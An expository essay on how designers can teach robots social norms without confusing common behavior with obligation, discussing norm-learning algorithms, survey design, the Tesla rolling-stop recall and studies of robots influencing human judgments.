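
Suppose a designer is preparing a robot to clear tables in a staff cafeteria. The robot needs to predict how many trays it will have to collect, and the designer needs to decide whether it should remind people to take away their own. The designer can measure all the quantities by taking a count and surveying three groups drawn from everyone who eats there, including the cleaners.

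| Source | Question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| An observer | Of 100 diners who left on Tuesday, how many took their trays to the rack? | Behavior |
| Group 1 | Whatever people here usually do, do you yourself think that a diner who leaves her tray on the table does something wrong? (yes / no / it doesn't matter) | Personal normative belief |
| Group 1 | Do you yourself think that taking a tray back should be required, called for, encouraged, suggested or left to each diner? | Strength of the personal normative belief |
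| Group 1 | Should the robot ask diners who are getting up to take their trays back? (it should / it may / it should not) | Personal normative belief about the robot |
| Group 2 | On Tuesday we counted 100 diners as they left. How many do you think took their trays to the rack? | Empirical expectation |
| Group 2 | We asked 50 people who eat here whether a diner who leaves her tray does something wrong. How many do you think said yes? | Normative expectation |
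| Group 2 | If you left your tray on the table, what would other diners do, if anything? | Expected sanctions |
| Group 3 | Sam has always taken his tray back. Now [10 / 90] in 100 diners return theirs, and [10 / 90] in 100 say that diners should. How likely is Sam to keep returning his? | Conditional preference, as respondents imagine it in someone else |

The observer's count comes first because the designer needs it to check the guesses in group 2. Counting trays also means that nobody has to admit to leaving one. Görges and Nosenzo warn that people are more tempted to justify themselves when the same survey also covers their own behavior, which is another reason to count instead of asking. Diners may become tidier if they see an observer taking notes, so counting the trays left on tables after lunch would be better still.

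Group 2 guesses how many of 50 people gave a certain answer. Because those people really answered, the designer can check each guess and offer a free coffee to anyone who comes within five of the right number. The guess is about what the 50 people said, which may differ from what they think, though the difference should be small on a question about trays.

In group 3, each respondent reads only one of the four versions of Sam's story, so she doesn't see what the designer is varying. This makes it the most expensive group, because it needs enough people for four comparisons. With 50 people, a result of 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. A designer who only wants to know whether the robot may remind people could leave group 3 out. It is necessary if the robot might change the practice itself, for example if diners stop returning their trays because a machine now collects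 them.

The question about the robot has to be separate from the questions about diners. Group 1 may think leaving a tray is wrong and still not want a robot to remind them. The designer should also ask group 2 to guess the answers to that question, because people may put up with a robot's reminders only because they think everyone else wants them.

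## Turning answers into norms without turning habits into duties

A robot can't consult questionnaires while it works, so designers have to condense the answers into entries that its planning software can use. In doing so, they can confuse what people do with what people approve of, even if the survey separated the two.

### An interval for each norm

The learning algorithm that Sarathy and colleagues published in 2017 processes evidence one piece at a time and records the robot's uncertainty about each norm. A norm consists of a context, an action, a type (obligatory, forbidden or permissible) and an interval [α, β]. The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of uncertainty that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it. The belief, α, is the weight of evidence for the norm, and the plausibility, β, is one minus the weight of evidence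 against it.

A robot gives a norm the interval [0, 1] if it knows nothing about the norm and [1, 1] if it is certain of it. In the researchers' library example, the obligation to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], so the robot is fairly sure of it. The obligation to talk has [0, 0.3], so the robot is fairly sure there is no such duty. The prohibition on talking has [0.3, 0.6], meaning the robot has little evidence either way.

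The evidence comes from sources, such as a visitor, a librarian or a sign by the door. For each norm, a source supplies an endorsement, which is 1 if the source supports the norm, 0 if it rejects it and "unknown" otherwise. The algorithm goes through the sources in turn and moves both ends of the interval towards what the new source indicates:

α(new) = (1 − *w*) α(old) + *w* α(source)

β(new) = (1 − *w*) β(old) + *w* β(source)

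Here *w* is the weight of the new source, which the paper writes as *p*₂. A plain yes (1) sets both source values to 1, and a plain no (0) sets both to 0. With a weight of 0.1, one yes moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and one no moves it to [0, 0.9]. If all *n* sources say yes, β stays at 1 and α rises to 1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ.

Sarathy and colleagues ran the algorithm on the picture survey's yes-or-no answers about permission. They fed these answers to two simulated agents as if the agents were watching people while walking from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, while Agent 2 was unsure near the door.

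| Is it permitted? | Respondents who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | [0.63, 1.0] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

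The algorithm worked as intended. Agent 1 kept the two rooms separate and remained uncertain where it had no data. Agent 2 attributed some of the boardroom answers to the library and inferred that talking in the library was probably fine. Wherever Agent 1 had data, its interval was about 0.37 wide, both for reading, which everyone allowed, and for talking, on which people disagreed. The width depends on how much evidence the agent has and how heavily each piece counts, not on whether people agree.

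The order of the sources can also greatly affect the result. Suppose twenty people say yes and then ten say no, each with a weight of 0.1. The interval ends at [0.31, 0.35]. If the same ten noes come first, it ends at [0.88, 0.92]. A fixed weight favors recent answers, which is useful when a norm is changing, but the order in which questionnaires come back is usually irrelevant. For surveys, a designer can instead give the first source a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on. If *y* of *n* people say yes, the interval is then [*y*/(*n* + 1), (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 1)] in any order.

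Ayub and Wagner adopted the interval for their Pepper robot but set it to [1, 1] if the first answer was yes and [0, 0] if it was no. Pepper therefore treated a rule as certain after hearing from one person once, which loses the main benefit of using an interval.

### From quiet visitors to a duty of silence

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm only on survey answers, but they meant it to learn from observation as well. For example, they write that seeing a person be quiet in the library "can be interpreted as showing that this person endorses" the norm that one is obligated to be quiet there, which turns what people do into what they ought to do.

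With a weight of 0.1 and a starting interval of [0, 1], observing ten quiet visitors narrows the interval for an obligation to be quiet to [0.65, 1], and observing twenty narrows it to [0.88, 1]. This conclusion is correct in a library. But if the robot watches twenty diners put milk in their coffee, the same calculation gives [0.88, 1] for a duty to take milk, because it doesn't distinguish obeying a rule from liking the taste. Giving observations less weight only delays the error. At a weight of 0.01, the robot needs about 105 diners instead of ten to reach 0.65, and a busy cafeteria serves that many in one lunch.

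The published test covered only permission, so it couldn't reveal this problem. If people read in a library and nobody minds, reading there is very probably permissible. Behavior is much weaker evidence of obligation, because people who have to do something look the same as people who merely want to do it.

One possible defense of this step is that people learn this way too. The newcomer in the library example also notices signs, frowns and the age of the person running between the shelves. The format can include signs as well as people, and it can give an expert more weight than a child. But a frown and a quiet visitor are evidence of different things, and if both are recorded as a 1 for the same obligation, the robot can't later tell which of them its belief rests on.

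### Two numbers for each action

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz give each action in a context both an estimate of its prevalence and a demand value, which runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). Taking milk might be nearly as common as queuing, but its demand value would be 0.5 instead of nearly 1, so a robot with both numbers wouldn't mistake it for a duty.

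Keeping the numbers separate helps only if the robot also learns them separately. Although they think that neither number can stand in for the other, Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest as a first approximation that demand is a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how serious the consequences are. In the simplest form, this would be

demand = *a* + *b* × prevalence + *c* × severity

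Taking milk harms nobody and neither does leaving it out, so its severity is zero. If *b* is positive, the formula still estimates a higher demand for milk as more people take it, and a higher demand for milk than for black coffee wherever milk is more popular. Applying the formula only to norms would exclude milk, because nobody demands it and the researchers' definition requires demand. But a robot that is still learning needs an estimate of demand to find out which practices are norms. Multiplying prevalence by severity would bring the estimate for milk to zero. It would also give a very low estimate for a rule that most people endorse and few keep, which is a case the second number is supposed to capture.

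They also list compliance as one of three kinds of evidence for demand, along with how strongly people word their demands and how severely they react to violations. Compliance seems reasonable as supporting evidence, since people tend to follow stronger norms more consistently. A designer could let compliance raise the demand for an action only after there is some evidence of the other two kinds.

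Malle, Bello and Scheutz also mention a proposal to represent prevalence as the uncertainty around the demand value, so that each norm has one interval instead of two numbers. This would not work with the intervals of the 2017 algorithm, because they narrow as answers come in, whether or not people keep the rule. A rule with answers from a hundred people would therefore seem more widely kept than one with answers from only five.

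An average demand value of 0.5 can mean that everyone thinks an action is optional, or that half the group requires it and half forbids it. In the first case the robot can either take the action or not, but in the second it should be careful. Storing the number of people who gave each answer is safer than storing only the average, which can be calculated when the robot needs it.

The two numbers probably also need to change at different speeds. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) simulates people deciding whether to get vaccinated. Each person's own moral standard updates at a rate of 0.01, her belief about what others approve of at 0.1, and her belief about what others do at 1. The paper cites evidence from the Swiss COVID-19 vaccination campaign that beliefs about behavior closely followed actual vaccination, while the tone of the media mainly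 shaped beliefs about approval. The exact rates are modelling choices, but a cafeteria robot could reasonably update its tray count every day and its record of what diners approve of only after a new survey.

### Learning from what people say

The wording of a statement often shows whether it concerns what people do or what they approve of. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that uses this difference. It stores each norm as a frame with slots for a behavior, a context, an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a prevalence, which ranges from "never" to "continuously". Either of the last two slots may stay empty. "You should not steal" fills the evaluation slot and "People sometimes steal" fills the prevalence slot, and neither statement affects the other.

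In Olson and Forbus's system, a descriptive norm is a frame whose prevalence is "often" or "continuously", and an injunctive norm is one whose evaluation is "obligatory" or "impermissible". They deliberately drop the requirement that people both follow a rule and demand it, which they call an "optimal world assumption". Their example is cheating, which is common although most people think it impermissible.

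The system treats "should", "must", "ought to" and bare commands such as "Sit in church" as signs of an obligation, "can" and "may" as signs of an option, and "should not" and "do not" as signs of a prohibition. Words such as "often" and "rarely" mark a statement about practice. Olson and Forbus taught the system 100 sentences, half of them norms and half statements about practice, which they wrote themselves or simplified from etiquette books and websites. It recognised all 100 and mistook 4 of 135 other sentences for norms. It then correctly answered all 47 questions about what one should do and all 47 about what people do.

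This shows that one system can learn both kinds of norm without confusing them, but the conditions were easy because the sentences contained the words the system looks for. If a diner says "People here take their trays back", without "should" or "often", a robot should ask whether she is describing a habit or a duty, as a person would have to.

Olson and Forbus also use Dempster-Shafer theory, but they combine evidence differently. They give each statement a weight of 0.9 for what it asserts and leave 0.1 for the chance that it is unreliable. Dempster's rule then multiplies the weights and discards combinations that contradict each other. After one "should", the obligation has the interval [0.9, 1], and after two it has [0.99, 1]. In their example of eating on a bus, the robot gets conflicting statements from a bus driver, two friends, a stranger and a sign. It ends with a belief of about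 0.47 that eating is optional, 0.47 that it is impermissible and 0.04 that it is obligatory.

Dempster's rule suits witnesses who report on a single fact, such as whether a bus company bans food, but it summarises surveys poorly. If 51 diners say that one should return trays and 49 say that one should not, opposing statements cancel out in pairs, two statements in favour remain, and the robot's belief that there is a duty to return trays is about 0.99. The weighted average from the 2017 algorithm would leave it at about 0.5, which describes the group much better. Olson and Forbus tested their system on only a few statements per norm, where this problem hardly matters. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) later modified Dempster's rule so that a system could learn what a population believes from what its members say.

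Dempster-Shafer theory can also handle the quiet visitors. Olson and Forbus imagine a child at a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor. Nobody objects, so throwing shells is either obligatory or optional, and the child can't tell which. The theory allows weight to be put on the pair {obligatory, optional} without deciding how to divide it. If a robot treats each of ten quiet visitors this way, with the 2017 algorithm and a weight of 0.1, its interval for "being quiet is permissible" rises to [0.65, 1], while the interval for "being quiet is obligatory" stays at [0, 1]. The robot then has evidence that silence is acceptable but none that it is a duty. Only a statement, a sign or a reaction to noise could provide evidence of a duty. Olson and Forbus describe this treatment but didn't need it in their tests, since all their evidence was explicit.

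*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) omits the prevalence slot. Its system learns only from what the paper calls normative testimony, such as "Do not share my medical records". It does not treat observed behavior as evidence, so it cannot turn a habit into a duty. It also uses norms only to constrain plans it already has, so even "You must share my medical records with my children" merely permits it to share them. If a robot using this system learned a duty to take milk, it would conclude only that it may pour some.

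But such a robot can't predict what people will do, and no norm would prompt it to wipe a table. It also needs a default for actions nobody has mentioned. Olson and colleagues offer two, one that forbids whatever nobody has permitted and one that permits whatever nobody has forbidden. They recommend the first for sensitive matters such as personal information and the second for simple acts like walking. Under the first default, a cafeteria robot would not pour milk until somebody gave it permission.

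### When behavior is the only evidence

Sometimes a designer has no answers and must work from what people do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists several clues that a norm lies behind a behavior:

- People do it in very similar ways. A queue is orderly, while people eat the ice cream they queued for in all sorts of ways.
- It costs them something. Everyone would rather order at once than wait.
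- It benefits others, as holding a door does.
- Others react when somebody fails to do it.

Taking milk fails all four tests and queuing passes them. But these clues can also mislead. Climbing the stairs instead of taking the lift takes effort, but people may do it only for the exercise. Malle, Bello and Scheutz also noted in 2019 that no existing algorithm could use the costs and benefits of an action, because doing so would require working out what people want and what they gave up.

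*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) goes some way towards separating norms from habits by modeling behavior as the result of both individual desires and norms shared by everyone in a setting. A learner of this kind can explain milk in coffee as a matter of taste if tastes vary. But if nearly every diner liked milk, that taste would look much like a shared rule.

Another approach, close to that of Wynn and colleagues, looks only at reactions. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines choosing one option over another as normative if there is a general convention of rewarding that choice or punishing the opposite one. By this test, taking milk is not a norm, however many people do it. The test also excludes rules that people sincerely endorse but never enforce, which a survey can find by asking.

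### A survey of one hundred diners

Suppose a designer asks 100 people who eat in a cafeteria about four practices. For each practice, they say whether it is usual there and, separately, whether people should do it, whether they shouldn't, or whether it doesn't matter. On the second question, everyone not counted in the table chose "it doesn't matter".

| Practice | Say it is usual | What people say one should do | Norm from the "usual" column alone | Norms from both columns |
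|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning trays | 85 | 90 say one should | A duty | Common, and a duty |
| Taking milk in coffee | 80 | 5 say one should | A duty | Common, and optional |
| Taking calls at the table | 70 | 65 say one should not | A duty | Common, and prohibited |
| Wiping the table | 20 | 75 say one should | None | Rare, and a duty |

The designer counts an answer as the group's view if at least 60 people give it. A robot that treats whatever is usual as required would learn three duties, and only the one about trays would be right. It would treat taking milk as compulsory, although 95 people don't think one should take it. It would also learn a duty to take calls at the table, the opposite of what 65 people want, and it would miss the rule about wiping the table.

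A larger survey would not help. If the 2017 algorithm counts each "usual" as an endorsement of an obligation, with the declining weights described earlier, the duty to take milk ends at [0.79, 0.80]. The interval is narrow because the robot has plenty of evidence, but that evidence is about what people do. The same algorithm gives that duty [0.05, 0.06] when run on the "should" answers. The algorithm works for either kind of norm, so the designer can run it once for each column and store two results.

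Descriptive norms help the robot predict what people will do, and injunctive norms help it decide what to do itself. The robot can expect most diners to take milk and keep the jug full, but it has no reason to recommend milk to anyone. It can expect phones to ring at the tables and still not take a call there itself. It should wipe the table after clearing it, since most people think one should, but it should not expect to find the table already clean.

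To put the answers on Malle, Bello and Scheutz's scale, the designer could count "should" as 1, "it doesn't matter" as 0.5 and "should not" as 0, and take the average. The demand would then be 0.95 for trays, 0.53 for milk, 0.18 for calls and 0.88 for wiping the table. No rising straight line fits these values to the numbers in the "usual" column, because trays and milk are almost equally common and wiping, the rarest of the four, has the second-highest demand. Severity or some other factor would have to account for nearly all the differences in demand. Only the rule about trays would probably count as a norm under Malle, Bello and Scheutz's definition, which requires people to follow a rule as well as demand it. Olson and Forbus's frames would hold three descriptive norms (trays, milk and calls) and three injunctive ones (trays, calls and wiping).

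The "usual" column shows how many people believe that a practice is common, and 85 people could say that about returning trays whether 60% or 95% of diners did it. If the robot has to predict how many trays it will collect, an observer's count should replace the column. The answers about calls also show that people can think a practice is common and still disapprove of it. Since 70 people said that calls are usual and 65 said that one should not take them, at least 35 must have said both.

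The cut-off of 60 is arbitrary, but any cut-off from 36 to 65 would give the same results for all four practices. The rule about calls is the least certain because its support is only five people above the cut-off. With a random sample of 100 from a much larger group, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 56% to 74%. If the designer asked 400 people and the share stayed at 65%, the margin of error would shrink to about five points either way. Until then, the robot could keep its own calls away from the tables, which would be easy, and not interfere with other people's calls.

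## What goes wrong when common behaviour is treated as obligation

Treating "usual" as "required" in the cafeteria survey produced a rule that people must take milk. This is harmless in a table, but a robot that acts on it will bother people. Similar mistakes can make a robot too permissive or change the behavior it is trying to learn.

### A habit becomes a duty

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes a beach where queuing for ice cream is a norm and eating it is not. Suppose a robot attendant there watches 200 visitors, of whom 150 buy an ice cream, and all 150 wait their turn. These figures don't show that queuing is required and buying is optional. If the robot treats whatever most people do as required, it will remind the other 50 visitors to buy an ice cream.

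A designer would notice a mistake this absurd at once, but one is harder to spot when the habit sounds like a rule. If most visitors lay their towels parallel to the water, a request to do the same sounds like a plausible beach rule.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a common way of learning from behavior, works out what rewards would explain the things people do. Malle, Bello and Scheutz object that, without further information, this method can't separate actions that benefit the person from actions that benefit the community. Most such programs learn only which action is best in a situation, not why people choose it. The reason may be a norm, a desire, a habit or the human body; people walk upright, for example, because it is convenient. A robot trained this way can't explain a rebuke, because it has no recorded norm to cite. Kasenberg and Scheutz have developed algorithms that learn explicit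 norms from behavior. These can still mistake common behavior for obligation, but the mistake is easier to find because a designer can read "visitors must buy ice cream" in the list of learned norms.

The robot would correct exactly those people who differ from the majority, such as a visitor with diabetes, one who is fasting or one who can't afford an ice cream. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, point out that being corrected threatens both a person's good image in front of others and her freedom to do as she likes. They offer a deliberately simple model of when a robot should speak up. The moral benefit of a remark is

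Σᵢ ( |*S* − *S*ᵢ| − |*S* − *R*| )

added up over everyone who hears it, including the person corrected. *S* is how serious the violation really is, *S*ᵢ is how serious listener *i* thinks it is, and *R* is how serious the robot's remark makes it sound. A remark does good if it brings listeners closer to the truth. The model then subtracts a social cost, which grows with the number of people watching.

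Wen and Williams assume that the robot already knows the norms. If it doesn't, their model makes its mistakes worse. Suppose the robot rates going without ice cream as a violation of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and says so in front of ten people, who all know it isn't one. The robot calculates a benefit of 10 × 0.6 = 6, but the true figure is −6. The more people there are who know that no such rule exists, the greater the benefit the robot calculates from correcting them.

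Designers can detect when a robot has mistaken a habit for a rule by looking at how people respond to its corrections. People who have broken a real norm often apologise or make an excuse, whereas people corrected for ignoring a habit ask why. If the robot's log shows that many visitors were puzzled by a correction, the rule behind it is probably only a habit.

A robot should treat an action as a duty only once a survey answer, a sign or a rebuke shows that people demand it. Until then, it can still use what it has seen. For example, a robot attendant that knows only that visitors like ice cream can tell a newcomer where the stand is.

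### A common violation becomes a permission

When many people break a rule, a robot that learns from them may treat breaking it as allowed. Drivers, for example, often roll slowly through a stop sign when the road looks empty. In October 2020, Tesla released a function that let cars do the same in a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta).

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company had to file with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), this "rolling stop" let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). An all-way stop is a junction where traffic from every direction has to stop. Seven conditions had to hold:

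1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any of these failed, the car came to a complete stop.

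Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, then decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable it with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. The function had worked as designed, but Tesla called it a safety defect in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*. NHTSA (2022) said that failing to stop increases the risk of a crash.

The case shows how a machine that treated common practice as permitted would behave on the road, but it isn't an example of that mistake, because Tesla described the function as something it had designed and did not mention learning it from drivers. A system trained on recordings of human drivers could pick up the same behavior without anyone having decided on it, and a regulator would then have no list of seven conditions to examine.

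There is a serious argument that strictly obeying traffic law can be more dangerous than breaking it as other drivers do, because traffic depends on drivers being able to predict one another. A car that comes to a full stop where others roll through may be hit from behind, and one that keeps strictly to the limit on a fast road makes others brake or overtake.

The argument for matching other drivers is weak at stop signs. Tesla's rolling-stop function worked only when the car detected no relevant traffic near the junction, so there was hardly anyone to match except perhaps a driver behind, whom the car could warn by braking early and gently. A complete stop also protects people the car has missed by giving it more time to detect them. And people crossing the road had no say in the owner's choice to switch the function on. The argument is stronger for speed in dense traffic, but a designer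 would still need evidence about crashes, not just a count of how many drivers speed.

Common behavior is good evidence that something is permitted if nobody minds it, as with reading in a library. But drivers tend to roll through a stop sign when nobody is there to mind, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they are allowed to. A designer should let a system infer a permission from common practice only if the people the rule protects are present and could object. If a written rule and common practice conflict, the system can follow the rule itself and use the practice to predict what other drivers will do.

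A newer case shows that a car may break the law for reasons other than imitation. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged, covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). Reuters (2025) reported that NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some described cars running red lights or driving against traffic while changing lanes.

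Human drivers do such things much less often than they roll through stop signs, so copying them is a less likely explanation. Designers can look into this by comparing where the car and human drivers break a rule. If the car breaks it mostly at junctions where human drivers do too, it has probably learned to do so from them, but if it breaks the rule where they don't, the fault is more likely in how it perceives the scene.

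### Prohibitions disappear

When people obey a prohibition, there is nothing to observe, so data on prohibitions is lacking. This matters less for a robot that only copies what it has seen, because it will not do the forbidden thing either. But many robots plan, meaning they search for the most efficient way to reach a goal, and a planner can come up with actions that nobody has ever taken in front of it, including forbidden ones.

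Malle, Bello and Scheutz mention taking another person's ice cream instead of buying one. Suppose someone sends the beach robot to fetch an ice cream as fast as it can, and the nearest one is in a child's hand. In weeks of watching, the robot has never seen anyone take an ice cream from a child, nor anyone forbid it, so its records contain no evidence that it shouldn't.

More observation doesn't help a robot much in telling forbidden behaviour from behaviour that is merely rare. The robot will probably never see anyone walk backwards into the sea, but nobody would mind if they did.

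A robot can learn more from people's reactions, but these are rare. Savarimuthu and colleagues (2013) identified norms from sanctions in simulated societies. Malle, Bello and Scheutz note that in a real society, a robot could learn a prohibition this way only after seeing somebody break it or breaking it itself. Praise is no substitute, because people don't praise a visitor for not stealing. A robot could also suspect a prohibition whenever a rare act visibly harms someone, if it could work out what that person wanted and lost.

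Some prohibitions can't show up in human behaviour. A robot might be able to record every conversation within twenty metres. Most visitors would object, but there may be no custom against it, because no visitor has ever been able to do it.

To find such gaps, a designer can list everything the robot is able to do in a place and mark the actions for which it has no evidence. These actions need their own label so that the planner doesn't treat missing evidence as permission. The designer can then ask people about each one. Yes-or-no questions work better for this than asking people to list what is forbidden, because respondents in the picture survey recognised far more prohibitions than they thought to type.

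Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that checking every possible action against every prohibition could take too much computing. They suggest that a robot should plan mainly from the prescriptions for its current setting, which are few and safe to pursue, and ask a person when a goal isn't among them. A robot that works this way will ask before it takes a child's ice cream. But if habits have been included in the list of prescriptions, the robot will pursue them without asking.

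### A different role looks like a violation

In a classroom with thirty students and one teacher, about 97% of the people sit down and raise a hand before they speak, but the teacher does neither. Malle, Bello and Scheutz use this case to show that a system that infers norms from behavior may wrongly conclude that the teacher is violating them. A system that also corrects people would then ask her to sit down.

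The pattern of the supposed violations can reveal the mistake. People usually break a rule only now and then, and others react. The teacher "breaks" the rules about sitting and speaking all day, and nobody objects. When another teacher takes over the class, that teacher becomes the apparent violator instead.

It is safer for a system to take people's roles from independent information, such as a timetable, a uniform or a staff list, than to infer them from constant, unpunished exceptions to a norm. Inferring roles from exceptions would excuse too much. A student who shouts out in every lesson has no role that permits it, and if nobody objects to a manager who always walks to the front of the queue, the staff may be afraid of him. Malle, Bello and Scheutz treat the roles of the people present and of the robot itself as parts of the context to which a norm applies. In that format, "raise your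 hand before speaking" is a norm for students in a lesson, so the teacher is not an exception to it.

The norms for the robot's own role are the hardest to work out, because there may be nobody to copy. A robot that hands out worksheets is neither a student nor a teacher. It would take up a chair if it copied the students, and might tell them to be quiet if it copied the teacher. Only the people in the room can say what they want from it, and teachers and students may want different things. Their answers can also include rules that are unjust to one role, such as the separate tables for the cleaners. A robot may need to know about these rules but shouldn't enforce them.

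### The robot changes what people accept

Once the robot acts on what it has learned, it changes the behaviour it learns from. Suppose 80 of 100 regular visitors to the beach lay their towels parallel to the water out of habit, and the robot asks the other 20 to do the same. Ten of them comply to avoid a fuss. The robot's next count is 90, which makes the rule look stronger, so it asks again and perhaps five more give in. The entire increase comes from the robot's own requests. Visitors who arrive later see 95 parallel towels and a robot asking the remaining people to turn theirs, and may conclude that people here care which way towels face.

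There is some evidence that a robot can change people's judgments without giving orders. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) studied robots that ask for clarification, as a robot might reasonably do when someone asks for "the cup" and there are two. Robots typically generate such questions as soon as they notice an ambiguity, before they check whether the request is acceptable. A robot told to punch Sean might therefore ask which Sean, implying that it is willing to punch one of them, even if it would later refuse.

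Jackson and Williams recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 58. They all watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, told a person that an experiment had been running all night on one of two computers. Participants then rated, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), how permissible it was for the robot to knock over a computer and how permissible the robot would think it was. In a second video, a person asked Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over. In both versions, Pepper asked which one, the left or the right. Participants then answered the two questions again.

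Before the second video, people clearly thought that knocking over a computer was wrong, with an average rating of about 2. Those who then watched the exchange about knocking one over moved towards "permissible" on both questions. Their shift was about one standard deviation larger than that of people who watched the exchange about inspecting one, which is a large effect. The data were about 300 times more likely if the two videos had different effects than if they had the same one. The researchers had found a similar result in an earlier study, Jackson and Williams (2018), in which people read such conversations instead of watching them.

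The cause of the shift is less clear. As Jackson and Williams point out, the human's request may have been responsible, since people who see someone casually ask a robot to knock over a computer may conclude that doing so is all right. Hearing the idea repeatedly may also have made it seem less shocking. No group saw the request without Pepper's question, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The earlier study can't either, and in 2019 the researchers were still planning to test the alternatives.

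Even if Pepper's question did cause the shift, the norm may not have become weaker. Some participants may have decided that the computer was broken or unimportant while still believing that one shouldn't damage valuable equipment. Participants rated only what a robot may do, and did so immediately after a short video, so the study doesn't show whether they would treat a computer differently themselves or how long the effect lasts.

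Pepper's question also didn't come from a norm it had learned, so the experiment is indirect evidence about robots that learn wrong rules. It is plausible from the results that a robot's words can affect what people accept, but they don't show how much a robot would change this by stating a false rule.

As a simple precaution, a robot can check whether an action is allowed before it asks how to do it. Jackson and Williams suggest possible replies for when it isn't, including "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?", a plain refusal and a rebuke. Rebukes carry risks, however. Wen and Williams cite a study in which people thought less of a robot whose response was disproportionate to the violation, and they worry that robots that call out violations could become surveillance machines.

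To keep the robot's requests from adding to the evidence for the towel rule, the designer can have the robot log every request it makes and leave the people it has spoken to out of its counts. The designer can also compare the beach with a similar one that has no robot. If towels become parallel only on the beach with the robot, the robot is the likely cause.

### Labels collected for another purpose

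Even accurate data can mislead a robot if its designers collected them to answer a different question. Suppose people have labelled thousands of photographs of a hospital corridor by whether anyone is blocking the way, to help a robot steer. Later, the hospital wants the robot to enforce its rule against blocking the corridor by asking people to move. Reusing the labels seems logical, since the rule forbids exactly what they record.

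Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this kind of reasoning. They wrote four simple codes, namely a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts, and they had people on Mechanical Turk label every item in two ways:

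- In the factual condition, 20 people said whether each of the three features was present. They didn't see the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the features.
- In the normative condition, 20 people read the rule and said whether the item violated it. They then picked the features that justified their answer.

Answers in the factual condition produced more violations, although logically the two conditions should match. The gap averaged under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The results differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals on which people disagreed most, but for only 3.5% of the comments.

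The answers still differed from the normative ones when the researchers gave another group more context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, so a lack of context in the factual condition doesn't fully explain the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, perhaps because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, hurts someone. The experiment didn't test this interpretation directly.

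Models trained on the factual labels predicted people's normative judgments less accurately than models trained on normative labels, and they more often reported violations where people saw none. Randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels reduced accuracy by about as much. A hospital robot that reused the steering labels might likewise ask people to move when most of the staff would have let them stand there.

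Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for labels that record facts about one item, for example that a dog in a photograph looks aggressive. These labels don't measure descriptive norms, because they don't record how common such dogs are. The normative labels show how people apply a rule that the researchers gave them. They don't quite measure injunctive norms, because someone can judge that an outfit breaks a dress code while thinking the code ridiculous. Röttger and colleagues, whose work Balagopalan and colleagues discuss, use "descriptive" differently, for labeling that lets annotators express their differing beliefs. Anyone who reuses a dataset labeled "descriptive" should therefore look up the exact question that people answered.

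The study is a limited guide for robots because its codes were invented, the participants had no stake in them, and the effect was small for some kinds of item. Counting the normative labels as correct is also a choice. Balagopalan and colleagues consider it an open question whether it is better to establish the facts and then apply the rule, or to judge directly. For a robot that speaks to people about their conduct, however, there is a good case for judging directly, since a correction will seem unfair if people wouldn't have made it themselves.

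A designer can check for the problem cheaply by showing new people the rule and a few hundred of the old items, then asking whether each item violates the rule. If the new answers are consistently more lenient than the old labels imply, the designer should collect new labels, starting with the items people disagree on most.

### Stated ideals taken for practice

Relying only on what people say one should do avoids these errors in the robot's own conduct, but it causes trouble if the robot also expects people to do what they say. Suppose 95% of drivers say that one should stop completely at a certain junction, but only 70% do. If 200 cars pass through in a day, a delivery robot that plans by the first figure will expect 10 of them to roll through, when 60 will, and it may eventually cross in front of one.

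Such a robot may also misread the people it works among in situations where they need someone else to be careful. If it reports unusual events, it will report nearly a third of drivers as exceptions, though they are part of normal traffic. A robot that takes a hospital's hygiene rules as a description of the ward will assume that visitors have disinfected their hands and won't offer them disinfectant.

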